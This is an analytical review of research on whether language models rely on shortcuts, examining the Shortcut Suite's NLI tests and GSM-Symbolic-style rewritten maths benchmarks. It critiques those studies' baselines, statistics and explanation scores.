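The three closed models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro. The five open-weight models were ChatGLM3-6B, Mistral-7B and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. All eight date from 2023, and an appendix adds two Llama 3 models from 2024.

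### The standard set and the six shortcut sets

The standard set has 3,000 pairs from MultiNLI's development data, balanced across the three labels. Three of the six shortcut sets come from HANS, the template-based test for the overlap, subsequence and constituent rules. Each has 3,000 pairs, half supporting the rule and half conflicting with it.

For the other three sets, Yuan and colleagues altered the standard pairs:

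- **Negation.** They added one of six phrases to the hypothesis, such as "and green is not red" or "and no square is a circle". A model that links "no" and "not" with contradiction should then answer "contradiction" too often.
- **Position.** They added a phrase such as "and red is red" five times in a row, at the start or end of the premise or the hypothesis.
- **Style.** A program called STRAP rewrote the premises in the English of the Bible. One of them now contains the words "Thou and thy friends are not welcome here, said he".

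The added phrases are meant to leave the right label unchanged. If $s$ is a statement that is always true, then

$$q\land s\equiv q,$$

so a premise $q$ with $s$ attached is true in exactly the same situations as $q$ alone. The same holds for a hypothesis. If the judge paid the actor, it is also true that the judge paid the actor and green is not red. A model that answers the original pair correctly should therefore give the same answer to the longer one.

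The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of four models prompted without solved examples or a request to reason. The last column covers only the constituent pairs that conflict with the rule, such as "Unless the president saw the professor, the student waited" and "The student waited".

| Model | Standard | Negation | Position | Bible style | Constituent, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
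| GPT-4 | 85.6 | 54.3 | 67.4 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2 | 53.1 | 56.2 | 62.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 54.3 | 54.6 | 55.4 | 53.8 | 0.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 49.4 | 38.1 | 40.5 | 43.0 | 75.9 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that chat models often rely on shortcuts and that this significantly impairs their performance, but the effect varies widely by model and test set. GPT-4 lost 31 points on the negation set but only about 6 on the conflicting constituent pairs. Llama 2 13B lost nothing on negation but got almost every conflicting constituent pair wrong. Mistral did much better on those pairs than on the standard set.

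### What the altered pairs measure

If a model follows any of the three HANS rules, its wrong answers should be "entailment", and if it follows the negation rule, they should be "contradiction". For the position and style sets, Yuan and colleagues don't say which label a phrase at the start of a sentence or Bible English should favour. Lituiev (2025) makes this objection about style in *Review of "Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?"*. He considers the rewriting a perturbation because Yuan and colleagues don't explain what rule a model would be following.

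The rewriting may also have changed the meaning of some premises. Each pair kept its original label, and Yuan and colleagues report no check by human readers. Some of GPT-4's 15.6-point drop on this set could therefore come from labels that no longer fit, but how much is unknown without human scores on the rewritten pairs.

On the position set, seven of the eight models scored lowest when the extra phrases came at the start of the premise or the hypothesis. The exception was GPT-4, the best model, which scored lowest with the phrases at the end of the hypothesis. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models rely more on the beginnings of sentences than on the ends. But each position was tested on a different quarter of the pairs, and some of the differences are tiny. For example, Mistral's lowest score was 47.1%, with the phrases at the start of the hypothesis, and it scored 47.3% with them at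 the end.

Two of the six phrases added to hypotheses in the negation set make some official labels doubtful. "And history never change" is ungrammatical and, on most readings, false. "And nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical claim that a careful reader might not grant. When either phrase is added to an entailed hypothesis, the premise no longer supports the whole hypothesis. Each phrase appears in about a sixth of the pairs, and a third of the pairs have entailed hypotheses, so the official label is doubtful for about one pair in nine, too few to explain a 31-point drop.

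The other four phrases pose a more serious problem. Logically, any premise entails that green is not red, but MultiNLI's labels record the inferences of ordinary readers, who might answer "neutral" because the premise does not mention colours. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) treats formal validity and everyday acceptability as separate standards, and some inferences meet only one of them. If GPT-4 had been equally accurate on all three labels and then answered "neutral" to every entailed pair with an added phrase, its score would have fallen from 85.6% to about 57%, close to the 54.3% it got.

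There is some evidence against this explanation. Yuan and colleagues report that GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B gave more "contradiction" answers on the negation set, as the negation rule predicts. Llama 2 13B's accuracy gap was still about zero, even though its answers had changed. It had favoured "entailment" on the standard set, so the extra "contradiction" answers could correct some of its old mistakes while causing new ones. The paper does not break down accuracy on the negation set by label, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4's loss came from each kind of error.

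The position set offers a rough control, because a quarter of its pairs also have irrelevant phrases at the end of the hypothesis, but without a negation. The paper doesn't say which prompt produced the breakdown by position, but the averages match the results for prompts that asked for reasoning. With such a prompt, GPT-4 scored 81.3% on the standard set, 71.2% with five phrases like "red is red" at the end of the hypothesis, and 58.3% with one negated phrase, so the negation seems to have mattered for GPT-4. For the other seven models, the scores with non-negated and negated phrases are within five points of each other, and three models did slightly better with the negated phrase. The comparison isn't exact, because five phrases add more distracting text than one. Still, much of what the paper attributes to negation in these seven models may come from adding any irrelevant text.

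### Three labels on one set, two on another

Random guessing scores about 33% on the standard set, which has three labels, and 50% on HANS, which has two. Yuan and colleagues also report accuracy separately for supporting and conflicting HANS pairs, and highlight the drop from the standard score to each. As Lituiev points out, these separate accuracies are not directly comparable with the combined accuracy on the standard set.

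GPT-4 averaged 88.4% over the two halves of the constituent pairs, higher than its 85.6% on the standard set. It got 96.7% of the supporting pairs right and 80.0% of the conflicting pairs.

To allow for guessing, one can calculate how much of the distance between chance and a perfect score a model covers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}.$$

GPT-4 covers 78% of this distance on the standard set and 77% on the constituent pairs, so it has practically no gap. Gemini-Pro covers 64% and 25%, so its gap remains large after the correction. Mistral covers 24% and 25%. Its raw average on the constituent pairs, 62.4%, is 13 points higher than its standard score only because guessing is easier on those pairs.

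Even after the correction, GPT-4's errors suggest that the two narrower rules, constituent and subsequence, still influenced it on some kinds of sentence. It missed 20.0% of the conflicting constituent pairs and 26.5% of the conflicting subsequence pairs, but only about 4% of the supporting pairs in each set. It got every conflicting overlap pair right. BERT, trained on MultiNLI, had missed more than 80% of the conflicting pairs for each of the three rules.

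The answer format also affects how to read the scores on the two halves. The prompt that Yuan and colleagues print asks for a choice between three labels, even for a HANS pair. Both "neutral" and "contradiction" then count as correct on a conflicting pair, so a model that picks a label at random gets 67% of the conflicting pairs right and 33% of the supporting ones. Yuan and colleagues call Gemini-Pro's 47.2% worse than random guessing at 50%, but it is even further below the 67% expected from a three-way guess. Mistral's 75.9% is also less impressive against that baseline. On the standard set, Mistral answered "neutral" disproportionately often, a bias that would help it on conflicting pairs and hurt it on supporting ones, where it got only 48.8%.

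### How many questions the closed models answered

The paper describes sets of 3,000 pairs but doesn't report how many each model answered. The researchers almost certainly tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a tenth of that number, 150 supporting and 150 conflicting pairs per rule. A model's accuracy on 150 questions must be a multiple of 1/150, such as 91.3% (137 right) or 38.7% (58 right). Only about 15% of percentages with one decimal place fit this pattern, yet all 36 HANS scores of these two models fit it when the prompt included solved examples, a request to reason, or both.

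Four of GPT-4's six HANS scores with the plain prompt also fit the pattern, including its 80.0%. Gemini-Pro's scores and GPT-3.5's scores with the plain prompt do not, so they may be based on a different number of pairs.

An accuracy of 80% on 150 pairs has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. GPT-4's 31-point loss on the negation set is far too large to be due to chance. Smaller differences are less certain, including some that the paper interprets. For example, GPT-4 scored 85.6% on the standard set with the plain prompt and 81.3% when asked to reason, a difference of about 13 questions out of 300.

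Siket (2024), in another public review of the paper, noted that the researchers didn't report whether they sampled the models' answers at random, or with what settings. If they sampled at random, repeating the same questions could give somewhat different scores. He also found the code repository empty at the time of his review.

### Solved examples and requests to reason

Yuan and colleagues repeated each test with three other prompting styles. One added three solved examples picked at random from MultiNLI, another asked for step-by-step reasoning (chain-of-thought prompting), and the third did both, with GPT-4 writing the reasoning for the examples. They conclude that reasoning notably reduces reliance on shortcuts and that solved examples generally don't help.

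The table shows accuracy on the constituent pairs. Each cell gives the figure for supporting pairs, then for conflicting pairs, with the average in brackets.

| Model | Plain prompt | Three solved examples | Reasoning, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7 / 80.0 (88.4) | 94.0 / 92.0 (93.0) | 96.0 / 94.0 (95.0) |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.5 / 40.2 (53.9) | 96.7 / 9.3 (53.0) | 78.7 / 35.3 (57.0) |
| Llama 2 13B | 95.9 / 0.8 (48.4) | 92.4 / 12.1 (52.3) | 53.9 / 41.7 (47.8) |
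| Llama 2 70B | 77.8 / 34.9 (56.4) | 99.6 / 1.6 (50.6) | 72.0 / 25.3 (48.7) |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 79.4 / 14.6 (47.0) | 100.0 / 0.0 (50.0) | 76.0 / 28.0 (52.0) |
| Mistral 7B | 48.8 / 75.9 (62.4) | 72.1 / 48.0 (60.1) | 71.2 / 58.4 (64.8) |

With reasoning, Llama 2 13B's accuracy on conflicting pairs rose from 0.8% to 41.7%, but its accuracy on supporting pairs fell from 95.9% to 53.9%, and the average did not improve. The model no longer answered "entailment" almost every time, but it was no better at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The paper nonetheless presents the result as a success for reasoning, because accuracy on conflicting pairs rose.

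Reasoning raised the average on the constituent pairs for six of the eight models, by between 2 and 7 points. GPT-4's score on conflicting pairs rose from 80.0% to 94.0% with hardly any loss on supporting ones, but its score on the conflicting subsequence pairs fell from 73.5% to 61.3%. Mistral gained 20 points on the standard set, so its improvement on HANS probably comes more from answering NLI questions better in general than from avoiding one shortcut.

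GPT-4's score dropped 23 points on the negation set when the prompt asked for reasoning. When the prompt also included examples, the drop was 16 points, half the drop with the plain prompt. The standard and negation sets have the same balance of labels, so this comparison involves no trade-off between two labels.

Adding solved examples to the prompt moved several models towards answering "entailment", ChatGLM3 most of all. It gave that answer for every pair in all three HANS sets, so it got every supporting pair right and every conflicting pair wrong. It also scored 35.6% on the standard set, close to the 33.3% that always answering "entailment" would earn there. The model therefore seems to have given that answer to nearly everything, so its HANS results aren't evidence of an overlap rule. Its accuracy gap on the negation set was only three points because its standard score was already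 so low.

Llama 2 70B had a similar HANS score when given solved examples, getting between 1.6% and 3.6% of the conflicting pairs right. But it scored 57.8% on the standard set, so it was not giving the same answer to every question. It almost always answered "entailment" when a hypothesis reused the words of the premise and distinguished the labels better on other pairs, as one would expect from a model that relies on word overlap.

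Yuan and colleagues suggest that models pick up biases from the examples, which would agree with earlier experiments that planted artificial cues in prompts. They tested this by replacing GPT-3.5's MultiNLI examples with examples from each shortcut set. They write that the new examples gave better results than the MultiNLI ones but worse results than no examples. The second claim does not match their figures. With the new examples, GPT-3.5 beat its score with a plain prompt and no examples on seven of the nine shortcut measures, including negation (46.0% compared with 39.8%) and position (54.6% compared with 43.3%). It did worse only on the conflicting subsequence and constituent pairs, by 2 and 5 points, and its average over the two halves of each of these sets rose.

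The prompt can also change the score on the standard set. GPT-3.5 scored 56.7% there with the plain prompt and 71.7% with examples and reasoning. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) quotes a score of 89% on MultiNLI from another group's 2023 test of ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. The model version and the questions may have differed, but 56.7% probably underestimates the model's ability on ordinary pairs, which would make a gap calculated from it too small.

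### Larger models

Yuan and colleagues were surprised to find that larger models were more likely to use shortcuts when the prompt did not ask for reasoning. Llama 2 shows this pattern when given solved examples. On the conflicting overlap pairs, its accuracy fell from 75.3% for the 7B model to 48.5% for the 13B model and 3.6% for the 70B model. Accuracy also fell as model size increased on the other two HANS rules.

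There was no such trend with the plain prompt. On the conflicting constituent pairs, the smallest, middle and largest models scored 25.4%, 0.8% and 34.9%. Lituiev concludes that the results don't uniformly support the claim, and notes that the paper doesn't calculate a correlation between size and accuracy.

The appendix on Llama 3 compares only the 8B and 70B models. With the plain prompt, the 70B model scored higher on the standard set (74.5% compared with 62.2%) and on the negation, position and style sets, but lower on conflicting pairs for two of the three HANS rules. On subsequence pairs, it answered "entailment" more often in both halves, so its score on the conflicting half was lower (39.9% compared with 48.3%) but its average across both halves was slightly higher. On constituent pairs, it got only 11.1% of the conflicting half right, compared with 40.1% for the 8B model, and its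 average was 12 points lower. The 70B model was therefore worse at judging sentences with "if", "unless" and similar constructions, at least with this prompt.

When prompted to reason, Llama 3 70B got 71.6% of the conflicting constituent pairs right, but its score on the supporting pairs fell from 83.9% to 48.5%. As with Llama 2 13B, much of the apparent gain came from predicting "entailment" less often.

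GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the standard set and on all nine shortcut measures with the plain prompt, which is evidence against a general rule that more capable models rely more on shortcuts. The comparison can't settle the question, because the two models may differ in training as well as in size. The paper doesn't discuss why GPT-4 is an exception.

### Stated confidence

Yuan and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. The models rarely gave a figure below 60%, even on sets where they got fewer than half the questions right. The difference between confidence and accuracy was larger on the shortcut sets than on the standard set.

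The paper interprets this difference as heightened confidence in the shortcuts, but a model that always stated the same confidence would produce it too. If its stated confidence stays at 85% while its accuracy falls from 60% to 45%, its overconfidence grows from 25 to 40 points. Showing that shortcuts make a model more confident would require comparing its stated confidence on supporting and conflicting pairs. Lituiev suggests plotting accuracy for each level of confidence. He also notes that the researchers did not use the probabilities the models assign to their answers, which may differ from the models' stated confidence.

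### Scoring the explanations

When the models wrote out their reasoning, Yuan and colleagues scored it automatically in two ways. One of these, the semantic fidelity score, measures how similar the model's output is to the prompt. BERT converts each text into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Most models scored above 85% on every set. A high score is weak evidence of a good explanation, because wrong reasoning that repeats the premise and the hypothesis also resembles the prompt.

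The internal consistency score is stricter. A separate NLI model compares every pair of steps in the explanation, including the final answer, and estimates the probability that one contradicts the other. An explanation gets 0 if this probability exceeds one third for any pair, and 1 otherwise. A chat model's score is the average over all its explanations. Most scores were below 50%, which according to the paper implies that more than half of the models' responses contain contradictions.

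That inference depends on an NLI model that also makes mistakes, and the risk of error grows with the length of the explanation because the method compares every pair of steps. A five-step explanation has 10 pairs, and a ten-step one has 45. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of pairs, independently of one another, it would fail 40% of flawless five-step explanations and 90% of flawless ten-step ones.

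The explanation quality score is the average of fidelity and consistency. GPT-4's explanations scored lowest, at 51.3%, on the conflicting overlap pairs, even though it got all of these pairs right when it reasoned. They scored highest, at 72.9%, on the negation set, where its accuracy was lowest. The low score on conflicting pairs may arise because a good explanation of such a pair repeats both sentences. The checking model may treat "The lawyer encouraged the actor" and "The actor encouraged the lawyer" as a contradiction, although the explanation quotes them only to tell them apart. Lituiev criticises the paper for not comparing its scores with human ratings of the explanations, and these results suggest that the two would have matched poorly.

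The published scores also contain errors. One quality score for Llama 2 70B is 126.8%, which is impossible for an average of two percentages. It is the sum of the fidelity and consistency scores (90.1 and 36.7), which should have been halved. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro have identical consistency scores on both halves of the subsequence set and both halves of the constituent set, which looks like a copying mistake. The text also attributes two of the 13B model's consistency scores to the 70B model. The conference version that Yuan and colleagues published in November 2024 contains the same errors. They don't affect the accuracy figures, but they are another reason to give the explanation scores little weight.

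### Three kinds of error in the written reasoning

Reading the explanations is more informative than scoring them. Yuan and colleagues sort the errors they found into three types and give an example of each.

The first type is called distraction. In one example, the premise began with "red is red" five times, followed by "Look, there's a legend here". The model described the premise as repetitions of "red is red", ignored the rest, and concluded that the premise was unrelated to the hypothesis.

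In the second type, disguised comprehension, the model replaces the sentence with a similar one that means something else. In one example, it took "The doctors that believed the managers introduced the bankers" to mean that some doctors believed the managers had introduced the bankers. It then inferred the hypothesis that the managers introduced the bankers, the same result the subsequence rule would give.

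The third type is logical fallacy. Given "The judge knew the lawyer thanked the actor", the model wrote that we can infer the judge knew the lawyer, but gave no reason. Lituiev objects that the paper describes only hasty generalisation, which is one of many fallacies.

The examples make it plausible that some models match strings of words and then base their argument on the match. In another example, Gemini-Pro calls "The manager near the professor recommended the bankers" and "The professor recommended the bankers" syntactically identical. But the paper doesn't count the three types, so we don't know how common each is or whether it is more common on conflicting pairs. A mistake of the second type could also come from misparsing a difficult sentence, which people do too.

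### Sentiment and paraphrase

Yuan and colleagues also tried two of the shortcuts on other tasks. They added the negation phrases to sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where the model classifies the opinion as positive or negative. All eight models did worse, losing from only 0.7 points for Llama 2 70B to 8.0 points for Llama 2 7B. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 90.2%. The models also answered "negative" more often.

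GPT-4's loss on sentiment analysis is less than a tenth of its loss on the NLI negation set, even though both use the same phrases. The effect would probably be larger if "not" and "no" strongly biased models towards negative answers in general. A model can ignore a remark about green and red when judging sentiment, but in NLI the remark becomes part of the claim it has to check against the premise. This difference supports the suspicion that much of the NLI loss comes from how models treat an additional claim, and only part of it from the negation words.

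For paraphrases, the suite compares scores on Quora question pairs with scores on PAWS, whose pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. GPT-4 fell from 73.7% to 64.2% and Gemini-Pro from 75.9% to 47.4%. Six of the eight models scored between 47% and 52% on PAWS. They also labeled more pairs as duplicates than they did on Quora, as expected if they relied on word overlap. Unlike the tests that add phrases to existing sentences, this one compares different sets of questions, so some of the drop may come from a difference in difficulty.

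### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a rerun of the Shortcut Suite on models from 2025 or 2026. The existing results cover models several generations old, and other tests give only partial information about newer ones.

Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, without giving it solved examples. It scored 91% on MultiNLI and 82% on HANS. The nine-point gap understates the difference, because random guessing scores higher on HANS. GPT-4o covers about 86% of the distance from chance to a perfect score on MultiNLI, but 64% on HANS. The older GPT-4 averaged 90% over the three HANS rules in the Shortcut Suite, but on far fewer pairs and with a different prompt, so the two HANS scores are a poor measure of progress between the models.

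Min and colleagues also added a diagram of each sentence's meaning, written in Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR), to the prompt. GPT-4o's HANS score rose to 87%, but its MultiNLI score fell to 75%. They found that the diagrams exaggerated small differences between sentences and made the model reject more inferences, including valid ones. A model can therefore score higher on HANS by rejecting more inferences, without understanding the sentences any better, much as Llama 2 13B did when it reasoned.

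Honda and Oka included a collection of stress tests from 2018 that inspired the Suite's negation set. With eight solved examples, GPT-4o scored 78% on the stress tests and 91% on SNLI, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 84% and 90%. These gaps of 13 and 6 points are much smaller than GPT-4's 31 points, but the questions differ. The solved examples also came from SNLI, so they helped the models more on the standard set.

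In their results, DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small open-weight reasoning model from 2025, scored 60% on SNLI and 75% on HANS, which would make its accuracy gap negative. Part of that difference comes from the number of labels, since SNLI has three and HANS has two.

Asking for reasoning still brought moderate gains on hard questions, raising GPT-4o's accuracy by 4 to 5 points on each of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI. But when Honda and Oka had Gemini 1.5 Pro give reasons for every possible label, its score fell from 90% to 83% on SNLI and rose by less than 2 points on HANS. They suggest that ambiguous labels in standard NLI datasets may contribute to this trade-off. A model that examines a sentence pair more closely can find reasons for an answer that differs from the official label.

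Response bias also persists, though its direction varies. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* had models answer "yes", "no" or "undetermined" and found that most, with or without built-in reasoning, rarely chose "undetermined". Mistral 7B, by contrast, overused "neutral" in the Shortcut Suite. On HANS, these biases alone could change a model's score on the conflicting pairs.

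## Familiar benchmark questions rewritten

HANS and the Shortcut Suite can detect only shortcuts that their makers already suspected. Researchers can look for shortcuts without guessing them in advance by taking questions from a familiar benchmark, changing details such as names or numbers that should not affect how to solve them, and comparing a model's scores on the old and new versions. A model that does the intended task should score equally well on both, but one that relies on anything peculiar to the old questions, including memory of their answers, should do worse on the new ones.

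Comparing scores on the original and rewritten questions is fair only if both sets are equally hard. Changing names usually keeps the difficulty the same, as does changing numbers if the new ones are no harder to calculate with. Adding a step makes a problem harder for everyone, and some changes to multiple-choice options alter the task itself. When researchers rewrite questions without a hypothesis about a particular shortcut, a lower score does not show which shortcut, if any, caused it.

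### Fifty versions of 100 maths problems

Researchers have most often rewritten GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,800 grade-school maths problems that need only basic arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates by marking the names and numbers that could change and setting conditions on them, such as requiring a division to give a whole number. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 190. With $x$ and $y$ in place of 44 and 58, the total is $x+y+2x$.

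The researchers generated 50 versions of each of 100 questions, making 50 test sets. They checked ten versions of each question by hand and reviewed any version that fewer than two models had answered correctly. In further sets, they removed a clause from each problem, added one or two clauses, or added an irrelevant statement. They gave each of the 25 models they tested eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. The table gives the accuracy of ten of these models in per cent. Every column except the first is an average over the 50 sets.

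| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | One clause fewer | One clause more | Two clauses more | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 85.9 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 79.5 | 53.8 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 84.4 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0 | 88.3 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 30.0 |
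| GPT-4o mini | 95.0 | 91.7 | 92.5 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 54.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.9 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42.0 | 30.5 | 44.9 | 13.1 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Most models scored between 3 and 12 points lower when the questions had new names and numbers. GPT-4o's score hardly dropped, and o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, scored slightly higher. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training. Scores stayed close to the original scores when they changed only the names, fell more when they changed the numbers, and fell most when they changed both.

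Added clauses make the problems harder. In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. One extra clause lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, which brings the total to $24. A second clause takes 25% off any bill above $10, which brings it to $18. Gemma 2 9B's score fell by 5 points, then another 11, then another 26 as the problems went from the shortest version to the longest.

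Mirzadeh and colleagues see this accelerating decline as a sign that the models match patterns instead of reasoning. But they concede that a clause does not always add exactly one step, and earlier mistakes also carry over into a late step such as the discount. People would probably make more errors on the longer problems too. Not every model declined, either, since o1-preview did no worse with two extra clauses than with none.

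The irrelevant statements lowered accuracy the most, from 85% to 18% for Phi-3-mini and from 96% to 77% for o1-preview. In the kiwi problem, the added remark is that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average. Oliver still has 190 kiwis, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. For some models, the researchers replaced the usual solved examples with eight other versions of the same question, each with a correct solution and no irrelevant remark. Most of these models still did about as badly.

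This looks like a shortcut in the strict sense. Nearly every number matters in ordinary GSM8K questions, so a model can do well by finding a use for each one, but that habit gives wrong answers here. Some of the added statements are less clearly irrelevant. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The official answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably take "if" as an instruction to exclude those items. Mirzadeh and colleagues compare the models with an imagined schoolchild, and without scores from real children we can't tell how many of the same errors people would make.

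### The dispute over the statistics

The drop from new names and numbers is small enough for chance to matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested it with a one-sample t-test, which treats the score on the 100 original questions as a fixed number $a_0$. It then asks whether the 50 new scores, with mean $\bar a$ and standard deviation $s$, average something else:

$$t=\frac{\bar a-a_0}{s/\sqrt{50}}.$$

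For Gemma 2 27B, with $a_0=92$, $\bar a=88.3$ and $s=2.56$, $t$ is about −10. Values beyond about ±2 are usually considered significant.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the original score is itself a measurement, based on only 100 questions. They proposed a two-sample z-test, which allows for chance in both scores. In its usual form, with $p$ as the share of right answers across both sets of questions,

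$$z=\frac{a_0-\bar a}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{5000}\right)}}.$$

For Gemma 2 27B this gives 1.1, well below the usual threshold of 1.96. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these assumptions.

The two-sample test also has a weakness, because it treats the 5,000 new questions as unrelated to the 100 old ones they came from. One can instead compare the score on the original questions with the scores on the 50 rewritten sets. The original score is 1.4 standard deviations above the mean of those sets for Gemma 2 27B, 2.6 for Gemma 2 9B and 3.3 for Phi-2. By this measure the evidence is weak for Gemma 2 27B and fairly strong for the other two models.

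Mirzadeh and colleagues also argue that someone who really understands a question will answer it correctly whatever names it uses, so a true reasoner's score should hardly vary from set to set. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart. But if it had an independent 79% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have had a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the actual standard deviation was 3. The spread therefore shows only that the model makes mistakes unpredictably. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that people also make unpredictable mistakes, although they believe human scores vary extremely little on such simple questions.

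Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the experiment on 20 of the open-weight models. Their analysis takes account of the fact that some templates are harder than others:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,V+u_j.$$

Here $V$ is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new version, and $u_j$ is the easiness of template $j$. If new versions are harder for a model, $\beta_1$ is negative. The uncertainty estimate comes from repeating the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the templates.

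Eight of the 20 models did significantly worse on the new versions when tested individually. With 20 tests at the 5% level, one false positive would be expected by chance. After correction for this, only Phi-2's drop in accuracy, from 60% to 40%, remained significant.

The other models' scores may also have dropped. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new versions, and the average drop across all 20 was 5 points, which is hard to confirm with only 100 original questions. The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions. If the numbers in the original questions happened to be easy, every model would do worse on the new versions.

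The original numbers were easier. Długosz and colleagues found that the new versions contained larger whole numbers, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. To account for number size, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, which gives 3.4 for the 44 and 58 in the kiwi problem. With this measure in the analysis, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. Phi-2's drop remained, but it disappeared when the model wrote a short Python program to do the arithmetic. It then scored 63% on the original questions and 67% on the new ones. Phi-2 could apparently work out what to calculate but made mistakes in the calculation.

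The rerun also casts doubt on some of the first paper's figures. Mirzadeh and colleagues list a drop of 24 points for the base version of Gemma 7B, the largest drop in their table, but Długosz and colleagues measured a drop of 0.3 points. The first paper lists the same score on the new questions, 25.6%, for both the base and chat versions, which looks like a copying mistake.

GSM-Symbolic's claim that changing names and numbers harms language models in general therefore does not hold up, and the paper gave no evidence of it for GPT-4o. A few small models probably did lose accuracy, partly because the arithmetic was harder. The harm from irrelevant statements is far too large to be chance, since even GPT-4o lost 32 points, but Długosz and colleagues did not retest it, the added clauses, or any closed model.

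### New numbers in 2026

*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (Barker, Lakha and colleagues, 2026) tried to avoid a flaw in GSM-Symbolic, its larger numbers. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B rewrote problems one at a time, with small numbers and no handmade templates. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. GPT-OSS wrote the total as $a+a/d$, with $a=48$ and $d=2$, and a program checked that this gave the official answer, 72. GPT-OSS then chose $a=30$ and $d=5$, the program computed the new answer, 36, and the text changed from "half as many" to "a fifth as many".

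The researchers used only problems that GPT-OSS had answered correctly in their original form and discarded rewrites that failed automatic checks. The table gives accuracy on the remaining rewrites from GSM8K and from two collections of shorter, more regular problems.

| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, rewritten | MAWPS, rewritten | MultiArith, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 81.4 | 74.2 | 98.3 | 98.4 |
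| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 83.0 | 80.6 | 96.6 | 98.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94.3 | 87.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |

Barker and colleagues report drops of 26, 19 and 12 points on GSM8K. They measure these from a baseline of 100% because GPT-OSS had answered all the source questions correctly, but the other two models had not. Gemma 4 answered 1,627 of the original questions correctly, so it got at most 86% of the 1,885 that GPT-OSS answered correctly. The corresponding limit for DeepSeek-R1 is 88%. The true drops for these two models are probably much smaller than reported, though their accuracy on the originals of the 732 problems that passed the checks is not given. A 100% baseline is generous even for GPT-OSS, because a model that sometimes makes careless mistakes would miss a few of the same questions on a second attempt.

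The near-perfect scores on the other two collections suggest that changing the numbers alone barely lowers scores. GSM8K's problems are longer, which gives models more chances to go wrong but also makes the problems harder to rewrite. A number may reappear later in the text in different words, and if GPT-OSS misses one mention, the new question no longer matches its answer. Only 39% of the GSM8K rewrites passed the checks, compared with 94% and 96% for the other two collections. Nobody checked the whole set by hand, and any faulty question that passed would count as a model's mistake. Barker and colleagues also warn that some wrong answers may be long responses that broke off before the end.

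### Fresh questions and changed methods

Neither of these experiments separates contamination from other causes very well. A rewritten question keeps the structure of the old one, so a model that has memorised the old solution can still follow its steps with new numbers. GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and others made in 2024, removes this help by using new questions that match GSM8K's in style and complexity. A model should do worse on GSM1k if leaked questions raised its GSM8K score, and equally well if it learned to solve this kind of problem. The makers kept the questions private, which stops them from leaking but also prevents other researchers from checking that they are as hard as GSM8K's.

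*MATH-Perturb* (2025) uses harder problems and edits some of them so that the original solution method gives a wrong answer. For instance, the smallest value of $x^2-6x+11$ is 2, at $x=3$. If the question adds that $x$ must be at least 5, the smallest value is 6, but a model that repeats the usual method will still answer 2. Like contrast sets, such edits test whether a model changes its answer when it should. They also make errors easier to interpret, because the wrong answer that the original method would produce can be predicted. But the new method may be harder than the original one, so a lower score could come from the added difficulty or from repeating the original method.

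### Alice's brothers and sisters

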